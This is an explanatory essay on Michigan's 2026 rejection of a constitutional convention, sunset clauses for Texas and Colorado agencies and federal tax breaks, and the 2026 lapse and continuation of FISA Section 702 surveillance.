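Since 1850, Michigan's constitution has required a vote every sixteen years on whether to call a convention. The state once had a rule like Hawaii's, under which yes needed a majority of everyone who voted in the election. In 1958 more people voted for a convention than against it, but the question failed because yes votes fell short of that majority. Citizens changed the provision by petition in 1960, voters called a convention in 1961, and the state adopted its present constitution in 1963. Voters then rejected another convention in 1978, 1994 and 2010.

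They refused again on 3 November 2026. The Associated Press called the result at 9:40 that evening, with 15% of the votes counted and 75.5% of those against a convention (Dailey, 2026, *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*). The final share may differ by a few points, but the margin was about as wide as in 1978.

The opponents included groups that usually disagree with each other. Planned Parenthood of Michigan and Right to Life of Michigan both urged a no vote, as did the state Chamber of Commerce, the United Auto Workers, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Catholic bishops' policy organisation. The opposition coalition included both DTE Energy, a gas and electricity company, and Voters Not Politicians, whose director was helping to lead a campaign to ban political spending by companies like DTE. The coalition spent nearly $3 million, according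 to House (2026), in *Michigan elections*.

Supporters of a convention were much less visible. Dailey names no organisation that campaigned for one. Snider, who works on the subject for a living, published newspaper articles attacking the opponents' arguments, and concon.info's *State Color Code* lists two of them.

Opponents mainly argued that a convention would let "special interests" control the rewriting of the constitution. They said rich donors could fund the partisan elections for delegates, who could then change any article. Delegates might undo amendments that voters had approved, such as the 2022 abortion rights amendment. Protect MI Constitution put the cost of a convention at nearly $80 million, and the Chamber of Commerce warned of years of uncertainty. Opponents also said that Michigan's citizens can already amend the constitution by petition, one subject at a time.

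Some of this was exaggerated. According to the campaign page, a rewrite would lock voters out, but the timetable on the same page has them electing the delegates and voting on the result. The complaint about a single vote on the whole text is stronger, because people might accept a clause they dislike to get others they want. That risk depends on how a state arranges the final vote, and Rhode Island avoided it in 1986 by asking fourteen separate questions.

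### Contentment or fear

Voters may have refused conventions because they are content with the constitutions they have, or because they would like changes but expect organised interests to control a convention. Both lead to a no vote, so the result doesn't show which reason applies, and the Michigan campaign appealed to both.

Changes in the vote over time are some evidence against the idea that people vote no because they are content. In the eight states that voted in both the 1970s and the 2010s, the average yes share fell from 45% to 33% (using Alaska's second vote), though Americans did not become noticeably happier with their governments over those forty years. In Hawaii the yes share fell from 51% to 37% between 1996 and 1998, too fast for people to have grown fond of their constitution. The campaign, or the prospect of a convention actually happening, probably changed their minds.

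Michigan's voters did want some political change. On the day they rejected the convention, they approved the ban on campaign spending by regulated utilities and by firms with more than $250,000 a year in government contracts. People who vote for such a ban are clearly worried about organised money, and the no campaign had built its message around that worry. But voters also rejected a convention by a similar margin in 1978, so the $3 million spent in 2026 can't fully explain the result.

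A third possibility is that voters want change but have an easier way to get it than a convention. Michigan, Missouri, Montana, Ohio and Oklahoma let citizens put constitutional amendments on the ballot by petition, and Illinois allows it for a narrow range of subjects. All seven yes majorities since 1970 came from the other eight states, which don't allow such petitions. Since 1985 the yes share has averaged about 37% in those eight states and 31% in the six that do. With so few cases this could be chance, but it fits the opponents' argument that Michigan doesn't need a convention. The petition route can't explain the result in New York, which doesn't have one and where 83% voted no in 2017.

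Oklahomans rejected a convention by three to one in 1970, but in 1994 most of them refused to give up the right to be asked whether to hold one. They did not want to leave the decision to their legislators, and they may have wanted the question as insurance even if they were content for the moment.

The coalition that warned Michigan voters that special interests would capture a convention included many of the state's best-organised interests. These groups spent money to prevent a convention, which is hard to reconcile with the simple version of that fear. If business groups or unions had expected to control a convention, some of them should have campaigned for one. Each had protections in the existing constitution, or at least had learned to live with it, and each could lose those protections if its rivals did well in the delegate elections.

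So fear of capture probably explains more of the recent refusals than contentment does, and the petition route explains part of the difference between states. The evidence is indirect, but a state could get better evidence by changing who may sit in a convention. Michigan would have elected its delegates on party tickets from the same districts as its legislators. If a state barred legislators and lobbyists, or chose delegates by lot, and the yes vote then rose sharply, fear of capture would be the likely reason for the earlier refusals. If the vote hardly changed, contentment would look much more plausible.

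## Expiry dates for state agencies and for tax breaks in the United States

The convention question leaves the old constitution in force by default, but American legislators have often given ordinary laws a sunset clause, which ends the law unless they renew it. Gersen recounts in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that Madison persuaded the First Congress to put an expiry date in its law taxing imports in 1789, months before he answered Jefferson. Madison thought a revenue law of unlimited duration offended republican principles. Another member, Elbridge Gerry, argued that without a date the president or a single house could block a repeal, which is close to Jefferson's complaint.

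Since the 1970s many states have put expiry dates on their agencies, and Colorado and Texas employ permanent staff to study each agency before its date arrives. Congress has put expiry dates on tax breaks, but it can renew them without a study. Comparing the agencies with the tax breaks gives some idea of what permanent review staff add.

### Colorado and the states that copied it

Governor Richard Lamm of Colorado signed the first state sunset law in April 1976. Medical and health groups had united against it the month before, according to the Denver Public Library's index of newspaper stories. These groups stood to lose from the law because it put expiry dates on the boards that license professions, and licences keep out competitors as well as unqualified practitioners. By 1982, 36 states had some version of the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*.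 Common Cause, a campaign group that had helped lead the movement, reported in *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) that a third of the states that followed Colorado had moved to expand their laws.

Other states were already retreating. South Dakota suspended its sunset law in 1979, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, and in 1981 Colorado's legislature took a first step towards repeal, though the law survived. Gersen explains that agencies spent time preparing for reviews and committees spent time conducting them, while the benefits looked small or uncertain. He quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who concluded in 1982 that the laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. Members of Congress introduced more than 70 sunset bills in 1975 and 1976, but Congress never passed a general sunset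 law for federal agencies.

In Colorado, an office in the Department of Regulatory Agencies still reviews each agency, and the legislature must then pass a bill to continue it. If no bill passes, the agency has a year to wind up its business. *The Sunset Process*, from the Colorado General Assembly, describes an exception for advisory committees. A new committee's first expiry date can be at most ten years away, but after that date legislators may continue the committee indefinitely, so it may never face a second review.

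### One review in Texas

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977 and still has the most elaborate system. Its Sunset Advisory Commission consists mostly of legislators and has its own staff. It usually reviews each agency every twelve years, and the commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2023) lists 131 agencies scheduled for review over the following twelve years.

A review begins with the commission's staff, who study the agency, take confidential comments from the public and assess whether Texas still needs the agency. The staff publish their recommendations, and the commission hears witnesses in public and decides which ones to adopt. Legislators then file a bill that continues the agency and makes the recommended changes. The bill goes through committees, both houses and the governor like any other. If the bill fails, the agency is abolished, though it may keep operating for up to a year while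 it closes.

The Texas Lottery Commission went through the sunset process in 2025. The review staff had found that its governing board was often passive and left the agency without clear direction. Legislators declined to pass the commission's sunset bill, so the agency ended. They passed a separate act that moved the state lottery and charitable bingo to the Department of Licensing and Regulation. That act adopted many of the staff's recommendations and ordered a narrower review of the lottery in 2028–29.

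Such outcomes are more common than outright abolition. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. They led the legislature to abolish 42 agencies and programs completely, and to abolish another 54 while moving or merging their work. Outright abolition followed about 7% of reviews, and the commission had already counted 37 of the 42 cases by about 2013.

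Abolition is too narrow a test, however. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations, and some of them made substantial changes. Texas's alcohol licensing laws had hardly changed since 1935, but after a review in 2018–19 the state cut the number of kinds of licence and permit from 75 to 36. In two recent sessions it also dropped 68 kinds of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 people and businesses, including cemetery brokers and guard dog trainers. Calabresi might still call these trivial, but for years nobody had repealed them.

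### How Texas counts its savings

The commission claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it. It calculates these figures from fiscal notes, which are official forecasts of a bill's effect on the budget, rather than from measured results. It also credits itself with every dollar a sunset bill saves, although legislators might have passed some of the same changes without a deadline.

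The commission expects its 2025 changes to save the state about $135 million, net, over five years. Its staff expect $147 million from a single requirement, that the prison system place inmates in rehabilitation programs sooner. If the prisons fail to do so, the package as a whole will cost the state money. The return seems to be falling. For the years 1982 to 2013, the commission estimated savings of $945.6 million against spending of $37.2 million, or about $25 saved for each dollar spent. The comparison is rough because the two periods start in different years, but it fits the slowdown in abolitions.

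Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make far larger claims in a 2025 study, which the Archbridge Institute summarises in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. They used about 60 years of data to compare states that adopted sunset laws with states that had not, and they associate adoption with a rise in output per person of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. That would add about 2.4 percentage points to a state's annual growth for a decade, which is hard to believe of a law that mostly reorganised licensing boards and small agencies.

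Jones and Quandt found that the average effect shrank considerably when they excluded poorly matched states, and that some groups of adopters showed small or negative effects. Most adopters acted between 1976 and 1982, which left few states to compare them with. Colorado and Texas also had oil and gas industries that boomed when prices jumped in 1979. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a policy organisation, and recommends stricter sunset laws.

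Jones and Quandt found that the gains appeared early and faded after about five years, a finding more credible than their headline number. They suggest that the first round of reviews cleared a backlog of weak agencies, and that the surviving agencies then learned how to pass. The Texas record looks much the same.

### The Texas Medical Board in 2017

In the spring of 2017, the agency that licenses Texas doctors was about to expire, although hardly anyone wanted to abolish it. It was one of five agencies awaiting renewal, which together regulated more than 200,000 jobs, by a Senate estimate. The legislature normally passes a "safety net" bill to postpone the expiry of agencies whose own bills have not passed.

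Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, presided over the Senate and wanted two other laws. One would have required voters to approve large increases in local property taxes. The other, the "bathroom bill", would have regulated which bathrooms transgender Texans could use. The Texas Tribune (2017) reported in May that Patrick said lawmakers would have to pass such measures to avoid a special session, and that the safety net bill was his main source of leverage. Conservative House members had already blocked their chamber's own safety net bill before a deadline, so the agencies' survival depended on the Senate. According to Community Impact (2017), Patrick refused to pass the Senate's bill when the House did not meet his demands.

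Only the governor can call a special session, and Greg Abbott now had to. He added 19 or 20 subjects to the agenda. These included abortion, unions, local government and rules protecting trees, according to Whittaker (2017) in the Austin Chronicle. If nothing had passed, the board would have begun to close on 1 September. The Texas Medical Association's *Medical Board Renewed; Special Session Ends* explains that the Medical Practice Act, which the board enforces, would have ended that day without any winding-up period. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the House approved the renewals unanimously on 11 August, and Abbott signed them within hours. The session ended four days later, and neither the bathroom bill nor the property tax bill had passed.

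The unanimous vote shows that the dispute had little to do with doctors, so the staff review could not help settle it. A deadline gives leverage to anyone who can block the renewal, and the leverage grows with the harm a lapse would do. Patrick got his special session but not the two laws, so the leverage had limits.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes a related objection to must-pass bills, arguing that special interests use them to enlarge government. It wants to repeal automatic abolition but keep the reviews. This would prevent anyone from using an agency's survival as leverage, but it would also remove the main reason for busy legislators to read the reviews.

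### The research credit

Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981 and gave it an expiry date. By early 2015, the credit had expired eight times and Congress had extended it 16 times, as Rao (2015) notes in *Ending the R&D Tax Credit Stalemate*. Congress made the credit permanent that December.

Congress renewed many of the tax breaks late and retroactively. *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2014 (“Tax Extenders”)* (Sherlock 2015) describes a law that President Obama signed on 19 December 2014, which revived most of the tax breaks that had ended a year earlier, but only until 31 December. Companies had twelve days to respond to the revived research credit before it and 51 other provisions expired again. A credit that Congress grants in December cannot encourage a project that a company finished in March, unless the company was already counting on it. The expiry date therefore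 had no effect on companies that counted on renewal, and for the others it weakened the incentive that Congress was paying for.

Having to renew tax breaks did not make Congress follow the evidence either. Gersen describes a tax credit for employers who hired people from disadvantaged groups, which Congress kept extending even though extensive research had found little or no effect on hiring. Renewal was not automatic, and Gersen notes that Congress let a tax exclusion for employer-provided group legal services expire in 1992 and made a credit for low-income housing permanent. But nothing obliged Congress to find out whether a tax break worked before voting on it.

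Gersen points out that temporary laws can also be misleading when treated as experiments. A company may rush to claim a benefit before it ends, which makes the law look more effective than a permanent version would be. If a law demands costly changes and looks unlikely to last, companies may put off making them, which makes the law look useless. Legislators who judge by these results will tend to extend the wrong laws.

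### Why budget rules reward short lives

Congress counts the cost of a bill over a fixed number of years, often ten, called the budget window. Over a ten-year window, a tax cut that reduces revenue by $100 billion a year has an official cost of $1 trillion if it is permanent, but $500 billion if it expires after five years. Legislators who have room for $500 billion can therefore choose between a permanent cut of $50 billion a year and a five-year cut of $100 billion a year. Many prefer the larger cut because they expect a later Congress to renew it. "Pay as you go" rules, which require legislators to offset lost revenue with other taxes or spending cuts, encourage the same choice.

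Senate procedure also encourages temporary tax cuts. Most contested bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a "reconciliation" bill about taxes and spending needs only a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, senators can object to anything in such a bill that adds to the deficit after the budget window closes, and its supporters then need 60 votes. Taxgirl's *Taxes From A To Z 2020* (2020) concludes that a majority without 60 votes has to make its tax cuts expire. Congress has in effect set a higher threshold for permanent tax cuts than for temporary ones.

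Orszag and Gale (2003), in *Sunsets in the Tax Code*, found that expiry dates had traditionally applied to fairly minor tax provisions, until the large tax cut of 2001 was set to expire at the end of 2010. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, reported that the number of expiring provisions rose from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s to more than a hundred a decade later. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, described expiry dates as a way of passing laws that are really permanent.

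Yin (2009), in *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint*, disagreed with this view. Congress never counts what a permanent tax cut costs after the budget window closes, because it never has to vote on the cut again. A temporary cut needs a new vote and a new estimate each time it is extended, so over the years Congress counts its full cost. In the example above, a five-year extension would be counted as another $500 billion.

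Kysar replied that this works only if Congress obeys its own rules, and nobody outside Congress can enforce them. Members can waive the requirement to offset a cost. They can also change the baseline, which is the forecast they use to measure a bill's cost. If the baseline assumes that an expiring tax cut will continue, extending it appears to cost nothing.

Later events support Kysar's argument. The tax law of 2017 made its main corporate rate cut permanent but let most of its cuts for individuals run only to the end of 2025. In July 2025 Congress extended those cuts, most of them without a new expiry date. Senate Republicans measured the bill against a baseline that assumed the cuts would continue, so the extension was counted as costing almost nothing. The expiry date had kept the cost of the years after 2025 out of the official estimate in 2017, and the new baseline let Congress leave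 it out again.

### Who gets paid at each renewal

Kysar also argues that expiry dates help legislators to extract money. An industry that depends on a tax break will contribute to campaigns and hire lobbyists to keep it. Legislators could threaten to repeal a permanent break, but a repeal has to get through committees, both houses and the president. They can end a temporary break by doing nothing, so the threat is more credible, and it returns with every deadline.

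Kysar's evidence includes two anecdotes from tax journals. A lobbyist explained that he would promise a client to fight for a permanent tax break, settle for one more year, and be hired again as a hero. A member of Congress, asked why the breaks were not permanent, answered, "I'd lose all my friends!" Kysar adds that when President Obama proposed making the research credit permanent in his 2011 budget, Senate Republicans wrote to him asking that it be extended and improved instead.

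Gersen answers that people pay less for a law that lasts less time. Suppose a tax break is worth *v* a year to a company, and a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today. A permanent break is worth *v*/(1 − δ), which is 20*v* if δ is 0.95, while a two-year break is worth only 1.95*v*. If the company pays the full 1.95*v* every two years forever, those payments are worth 20*v* today, the same amount it would have paid for a permanent break. In this simple case, repeated renewals bring legislators no extra money.

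Kysar's argument requires the simple case to be wrong, and she offers several reasons why it might be. Companies may care too much about the near future, or may doubt that a legislator can protect a permanent break after leaving office. Her main suggestion is that legislators collect more in instalments because campaign finance law limits how much a donor can give at one time. But her own figures make it doubtful that the limit constrains most donors. In 2008, on average, only about 12% of the money senators received from political action committees (the funds through which companies and unions donate) came from committees that gave $5,000, the legal limit per election, or more. Most committees seem to have stayed below that limit.

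Gersen thinks the overall effect on lobbying could go either way. Because a temporary law is cheaper to obtain, groups that could never afford a permanent one may start to compete. That may waste more money in total, but it also makes the benefits less exclusive to the largest interests.

Americans for Tax Fairness' *Corporate Lobbying on Tax Extenders and the GE Loophole* counted 1,359 lobbyists who worked on the expiring tax breaks between January 2011 and September 2013, more than a tenth of all those registered in Washington in 2013. The group campaigns against these breaks, and its report doesn't compare them with permanent ones, which also attract lobbyists.

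A study of electric utilities from 1998 to 2012 comes closer to a test, because it tracks lobbying as a federal tax credit for renewable energy repeatedly approached expiry. PoliSciData's *State Policies Fuel Federal Lobbying Over Renewable Energy Expiration* reports that in states without their own renewable energy policies, both supporters and opponents lobbied more when the credit was in danger. So deadlines can increase lobbying, at least in some places. But neither source measures campaign contributions, and Kysar's claim that legislators earn more from temporary laws still depends mostly on theory and anecdote.

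### What later legislatures gain

Gersen's case for expiry dates rests on information and control. When legislators know little about a new problem, a second vote lets them use what they have learned since the first. It also gives the panic that often follows a disaster time to subside. Lobbyists who must come back in three years have more reason to tell the truth, much as founders have to keep showing results when venture capitalists release money in stages.

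Legislators who write an expiry date into a law force a later legislature to take up the subject. Gersen cites a survey suggesting that in 1992 about 56% of congressional committee chairs found their agendas seriously constrained by expiring laws. But the expiry date also lets the later legislature change the law without first overcoming the obstacles to repeal. This remedies lock-in, provided that legislators reconsider the law and don't merely change its date.

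Kysar and Gersen disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kysar thinks Congress should generally avoid expiry dates but objects to them less for emergencies and experiments. Gersen recommends them mainly for new risks, such as terrorism after September 2001. Congress has also set expiry dates for surveillance powers, including one that expired in 2026. Neither scholar offers much support for expiry dates meant to make a tax cut look cheap.

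### What the standing reviewer changed

In Vice's *On Top of Everything, the GOP Tax Bill Is a Giveaway*, Howard Gleckman of the Tax Policy Center said that temporary tax breaks would work as intended if somebody studied them before each renewal. Texas's experience with state agencies supports this up to a point. Reviewers there recommend changes to an agency before legislators vote on it, and the legislature enacts most of them. The agency usually survives its expiry date, but with different powers or a different board. Congress mostly renewed the research credit and other temporary tax breaks in bulk, often after they had lapsed, and usually debated how long to extend them.

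The reviewer may not explain the whole difference between the two cases, because they differ in other ways. A tax break gives money directly to people who can lobby for it, whereas an agency often has critics among the people it regulates. Congress also had a budgetary reason to keep tax breaks temporary, which Texas did not have for its agencies. Several states abandoned sunset laws even though those laws required reviews, so a review alone does not guarantee success.

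Reviewers who work without a deadline also have an uneven record. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, in Harvard's JOLT Digest, reports that nine federal agencies examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A study published by 2014, covering hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies, found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. The results apparently depended on how seriously each administration took the work. A deadline at least makes legislators vote, and a reviewer gives them more to vote on than whether to extend the expiry date.

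Frazier wants both for laws about AI. He worries that AI will soon make the rules states are writing for it obsolete, just as driverless lorries may make obsolete the rule that a driver must set out warning triangles behind a stopped vehicle. He proposes sunset clauses that state in advance how legislators will judge the law, with law schools and AI researchers as independent evaluators. He also proposes "sunrise" clauses, under which a law takes effect only once the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. He thinks people who distrust state regulation might accept more of it on these terms. Gersen offers some support for this, though only from anecdotes, which suggest that opponents find a temporary law harder to stop than an otherwise identical permanent one.

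Outside evaluators could supply the expertise of the Texas commission's staff, but not their access to legislators. The commission includes legislators who can file a bill based on the staff's findings, while a law school can only publish a report. A lapse would also hurt different people. Nearly everyone in Texas wanted the medical board to continue, so even those who used its renewal as leverage eventually had to settle. If a law restricts what AI companies may do, those companies may be better off when it expires, and they need only prevent a vote to let that happen.

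## The US surveillance power that expired in 2026 and kept running

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), one of the most disputed surveillance powers in American law, expired on 12 June 2026. The surveillance continued under an allowance that Congress had attached to the law, much like the year Texas gives an agency to close down.

Section 702 let US intelligence agencies require phone and internet companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners outside the United States. Other parts of FISA generally require a court order for each target. Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence instead wrote a certification setting out what kinds of intelligence the agencies could collect and how they would choose targets, store the material and search it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly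 in secret, could approve a certification for up to a year. The government then sent companies orders called directives. The intelligence director's office estimated that the program had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The agencies could not target Americans, but they did collect messages that foreign targets exchanged with Americans. The FBI and other agencies could search the collection for a particular American's messages without a warrant. Critics in both parties want to require a warrant for these searches, but the agencies say that would slow urgent investigations.

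The power began as Stellarwind, a secret program the Bush administration started after the September 2001 attacks. After the press exposed part of it in 2005, Congress passed the Protect America Act of 2007 with a six-month limit. Section 702 replaced that law in July 2008 and was set to expire at the end of 2012. Congress was giving a large new power to agencies that had recently acted without its permission, and most members had little idea how the agencies would use it. Gersen's case for temporary laws fits this situation well, since the agencies would have to return to Congress and explain themselves.

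### Seven renewals

| Renewed in | New expiry date | What changed besides the date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 31 December 2017 | Nothing |
| December 2017 | 19 January 2018 | Nothing |
| January 2018 | 31 December 2023 | Agencies needed court-approved rules for searches; the FBI needed a court order to read the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | Nothing |
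| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | The FBI's internal approval rules became law; Congress banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime; more kinds of company had to comply |
| April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | Nothing |
| April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Nothing |

Five of the seven renewals changed only the date, and four of those five were short extensions to buy time. A short extension gets around a deadline by keeping the rule in force without a decision on its merits. It is also easy to hide. Kanishka Singh of Reuters found the December 2023 extension on page 2,353 of a defence bill more than 3,000 pages long.

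The April 2024 renewal nearly included a warrant requirement, but the House amendment to add it failed on a 212–212 tie (Connecticut Public, 2026). A renewal can expand a power as well as restrain it, and this one widened the definition of the companies that had to help.

### From April to June 2026

The Trump administration wanted to extend the power for another 18 months without reforms. Late on 16 April, House leaders put forward a five-year bill instead. It failed early the next morning, and the 18-month version failed soon afterwards. The House then passed a ten-day extension, which the Senate approved by unanimous consent that morning, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate passes 10-day FISA extension after House revolt sinks long-term deal* (2026).

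On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191 (Peller and Pecorin, 2026, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*). The bill included new oversight rules and criminal penalties for abuse, but no warrant requirement. House Republicans had also attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency. The Senate refused to take up the bill and instead passed an extension to 12 June, by voice vote. The House accepted the extension by 261 to 111.

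Any one senator can slow such an extension, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long campaigned for surveillance reform, used that power to bargain. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he gave way after the leaders of the Intelligence Committee promised to ask the government to publish a ruling the surveillance court made in March. The delay also suited Chip Roy, a Republican who wanted reform. He told the paper that each day without a long-term extension kept reform possible.

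By early June, negotiators seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) says he was known for using his housing post to attack people the president saw as enemies. Democrats who had supported Section 702 said they would not renew it while Pulte was Trump's pick. On 5 June the Senate voted against opening debate on a long-term renewal. *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up* (Knox, 2026) lists the seven Republicans who voted no.

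On 11 June, the House rejected a last extension, which would have run to 2 July. Its leaders had used a fast procedure that requires two thirds of the votes cast, or 278 of 416. The vote was 198 to 218, so the extension would also have failed under the ordinary majority rule. The Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse* (2026) counted 19 Republicans among the opponents. Some wanted a warrant requirement, and others wanted the Senate to pass the three-year bill. The House then went into recess, and Section 702 expired at the end of the next day.

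Like Dan Patrick with the Texas Medical Board, the Democratic leaders withheld a renewal they wanted in order to get something else. Their demand was more closely related to the law than Patrick's, because the Director of National Intelligence is one of the two officials who write the certifications. Trump's counter-demand was less related. *World Cup, America 250 face new risk with spy law lapse* (Reilly and Tiron, 2026) reported on 17 June that he wanted Congress to attach immigration policies to any extension and had moved to delay the confirmation of Jay Clayton, his nominee for permanent director.

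### How the collection outlived the law

When Congress wrote Section 702 in 2008, it planned for a lapse by including a grandfather clause in the same act. Under the clause, any order, authorization or directive already issued "shall continue in effect" until its own expiration date. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the old statute still governs these documents and the court still supervises them.

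The court had approved the latest certification on 17 March 2026, five weeks before the April deadline, so it runs until 17 March 2027, 278 days after the law expired. The government has some control over how long collection can continue after expiry. According to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, from the law firm Wiley, the government has in the past sought to renew directives before the statute's expiry date. If the court approved a certification on the law's last day, collection could continue for another year.

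Courts had considered similar wording after an earlier lapse. When the Protect America Act expired in February 2008, months before Congress passed Section 702, Yahoo was refusing to obey a directive issued under it. The act's transition clause kept directives in force until they expired. The surveillance court held that the directive was still valid and that the court could still enforce it, and ordered Yahoo to comply. A higher court affirmed without discussing whether the lower court still had jurisdiction. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) adds that Congress later strengthened the clause, which makes the government's case easier now than it was against Yahoo.

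The yearly certification works like a second, shorter sunset clause, with a judge in the role of the Texas review staff. The judge reads evidence that most members of Congress never see. In March 2026 the judge objected to tools that analysts used to filter what the agencies had collected. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the court found that narrowing results to one American's messages amounts to a search for that American, which is subject to stricter rules. The Justice Department decided to appeal. The court can only correct how the agencies use the power, not decide that the country no longer needs it, and its rulings reach the public late, if at all.

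### Whether companies had to comply

In June, nobody outside the companies could be sure that they would cooperate. Nextgov/FCW reported that two providers had privately warned in 2024 that they would stop complying if the law lapsed, even though the court had recertified the program that year. On the day of the 2026 lapse, The Washington Times wrote that some providers had begun to refuse in 2024, and that a motion to compel them often takes weeks or months. It also wrote that companies could turn down new requests because they would lose their immunity from lawsuits.

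Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favors a warrant requirement, told NPR that companies had no such choice. A company that ignores a valid directive risks a fine of $250,000 a day, and the court has 30 days to settle a challenge. The law also continues immunity for complying with any directive the clause preserves, and a company that refused would be relitigating a case Yahoo had lost.

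Goitein has the better argument about existing directives, and the Congressional Research Service reads the clause much as she does. The status of new directives is less certain. An administration official told The Washington Times that even an executive order could not authorize the government to issue new certifications or compel private companies to hand over data. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, did not consider the lapse a "horrific risk", but he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could have removed with a vote.

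On 17 June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the companies were "so far" still allowing the surveillance. It was still running in the autumn, which supports Goitein's view, although companies rarely discuss secret orders in public.

When the certification ends, the older part of FISA will govern this collection unless Congress acts. The government will generally have to apply to the court for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many current targets would probably not qualify, and no court could hear some 350,000 applications a year. One exception allows up to a year of surveillance without a court order, but it mainly covers channels that only foreign powers use. Agencies could also collect more abroad, where FISA mostly does not apply. In June two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration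 to look for other methods and, if necessary, to draft an executive order.

### The race to renew before January

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the new members take their seats in January, more than two months before the certification runs out. Supporters of Section 702 could therefore seek renewal from either the old Congress or the new one. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told Politico that the plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, before the old Congress ended. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to lead the House Intelligence Committee, explaining the hurry by saying that Congress would pass "a very different 702" if it waited until 2027.

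The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress in November asking it to restore the power, and warned that delay would endanger lives. On 12 November the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than 25 other organisations opposed adding the power to the defence bill at the last stage, when negotiators from the two houses agree on a common text and members have little chance to amend it. Wyden said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. As of 18 November the negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702, and on 4 December anoni.net still treated the question as open.

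Himes's remark shows why it matters who sits in the legislature on the renewal date. Voters had just chosen a Congress that would probably attach conditions to the power. A renewal in December would let the outgoing members set the terms for several years, and the new members could change them only by passing a repeal or an amendment, which Trump might veto. If the law was not renewed, Trump would have to accept the new Congress's terms or go without it.

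### Section 215

Another surveillance power has already lapsed in this way and has not come back. Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. From 2006 the National Security Agency relied on it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, which showed who called whom, when, and for how long. Congress renewed the section several times before Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, revealed the collection in 2013.

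In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the bulk collection. The section was due to expire at the end of that month, and it lapsed on 1 June because the Senate had not agreed on an extension or a reform. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived the section until December 2019 but banned bulk collection. Under the act, phone companies would keep the records, and the government would have to request those linked to a specific search term.

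The ban took effect only after 180 days. At the end of June the surveillance court allowed the agency to restart bulk collection for the rest of that period, so the program resumed after both the lapse and the reform. It ended in November. The narrower phone program that replaced it had technical faults and produced little intelligence, and the agency shut it down in 2019, while the law still allowed it.

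Congress moved the 2019 deadline to 15 March 2020 in a spending bill. The House passed a longer renewal that March, but the Senate did not act on it before the deadline. In May the Senate passed its own version by 80 votes to 16, after a proposal to require a warrant for Americans' browsing histories fell one vote short of the 60 it needed. Trump then threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill. The FBI went back to an older, narrower law that covers the records of a few kinds of business, such as hotels and vehicle rental firms.

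Section 215 also had a grandfathering clause, which was looser than Section 702's in that it set no final date for using the power. The FBI could continue to use the expired power in any investigation that had begun before the deadline, or for any offence that had taken place before it. A certification under Section 702 ends within a year, but an investigation of a terrorist group or a foreign spy service can stay open for decades.

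### Did the deadlines bring reform?

Privacy campaigners disagree about whether deadlines help them. Restore the Fourth's *Letting FISA 702 Lapse Will Not "Place Our National Security In Peril"* argues that before each deadline, officials warn of disaster and Congress often renews the law in a hurry, leaving reform for later. The seven renewals of Section 702 mostly fit this pattern. In 2012, senators even voted down proposals to make the government reveal more about the surveillance, and Snowden's leaks began about six months later.

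The best evidence on the other side is the fall in searches for Americans' messages. By the FBI's count, these fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The bureau had tightened its internal rules while it needed Congress to renew the power, and the 2024 renewal made those rules law. Himes, who supports the program, told The Record that the agencies had "really cleaned up their act". But the surveillance court had also criticized the FBI's searches, so the deadline was not the only pressure on the agencies. The true fall may also be smaller than the figures show, because the March ruling suggests that analysts may have used filters to pick out Americans' messages without counting this as a search.

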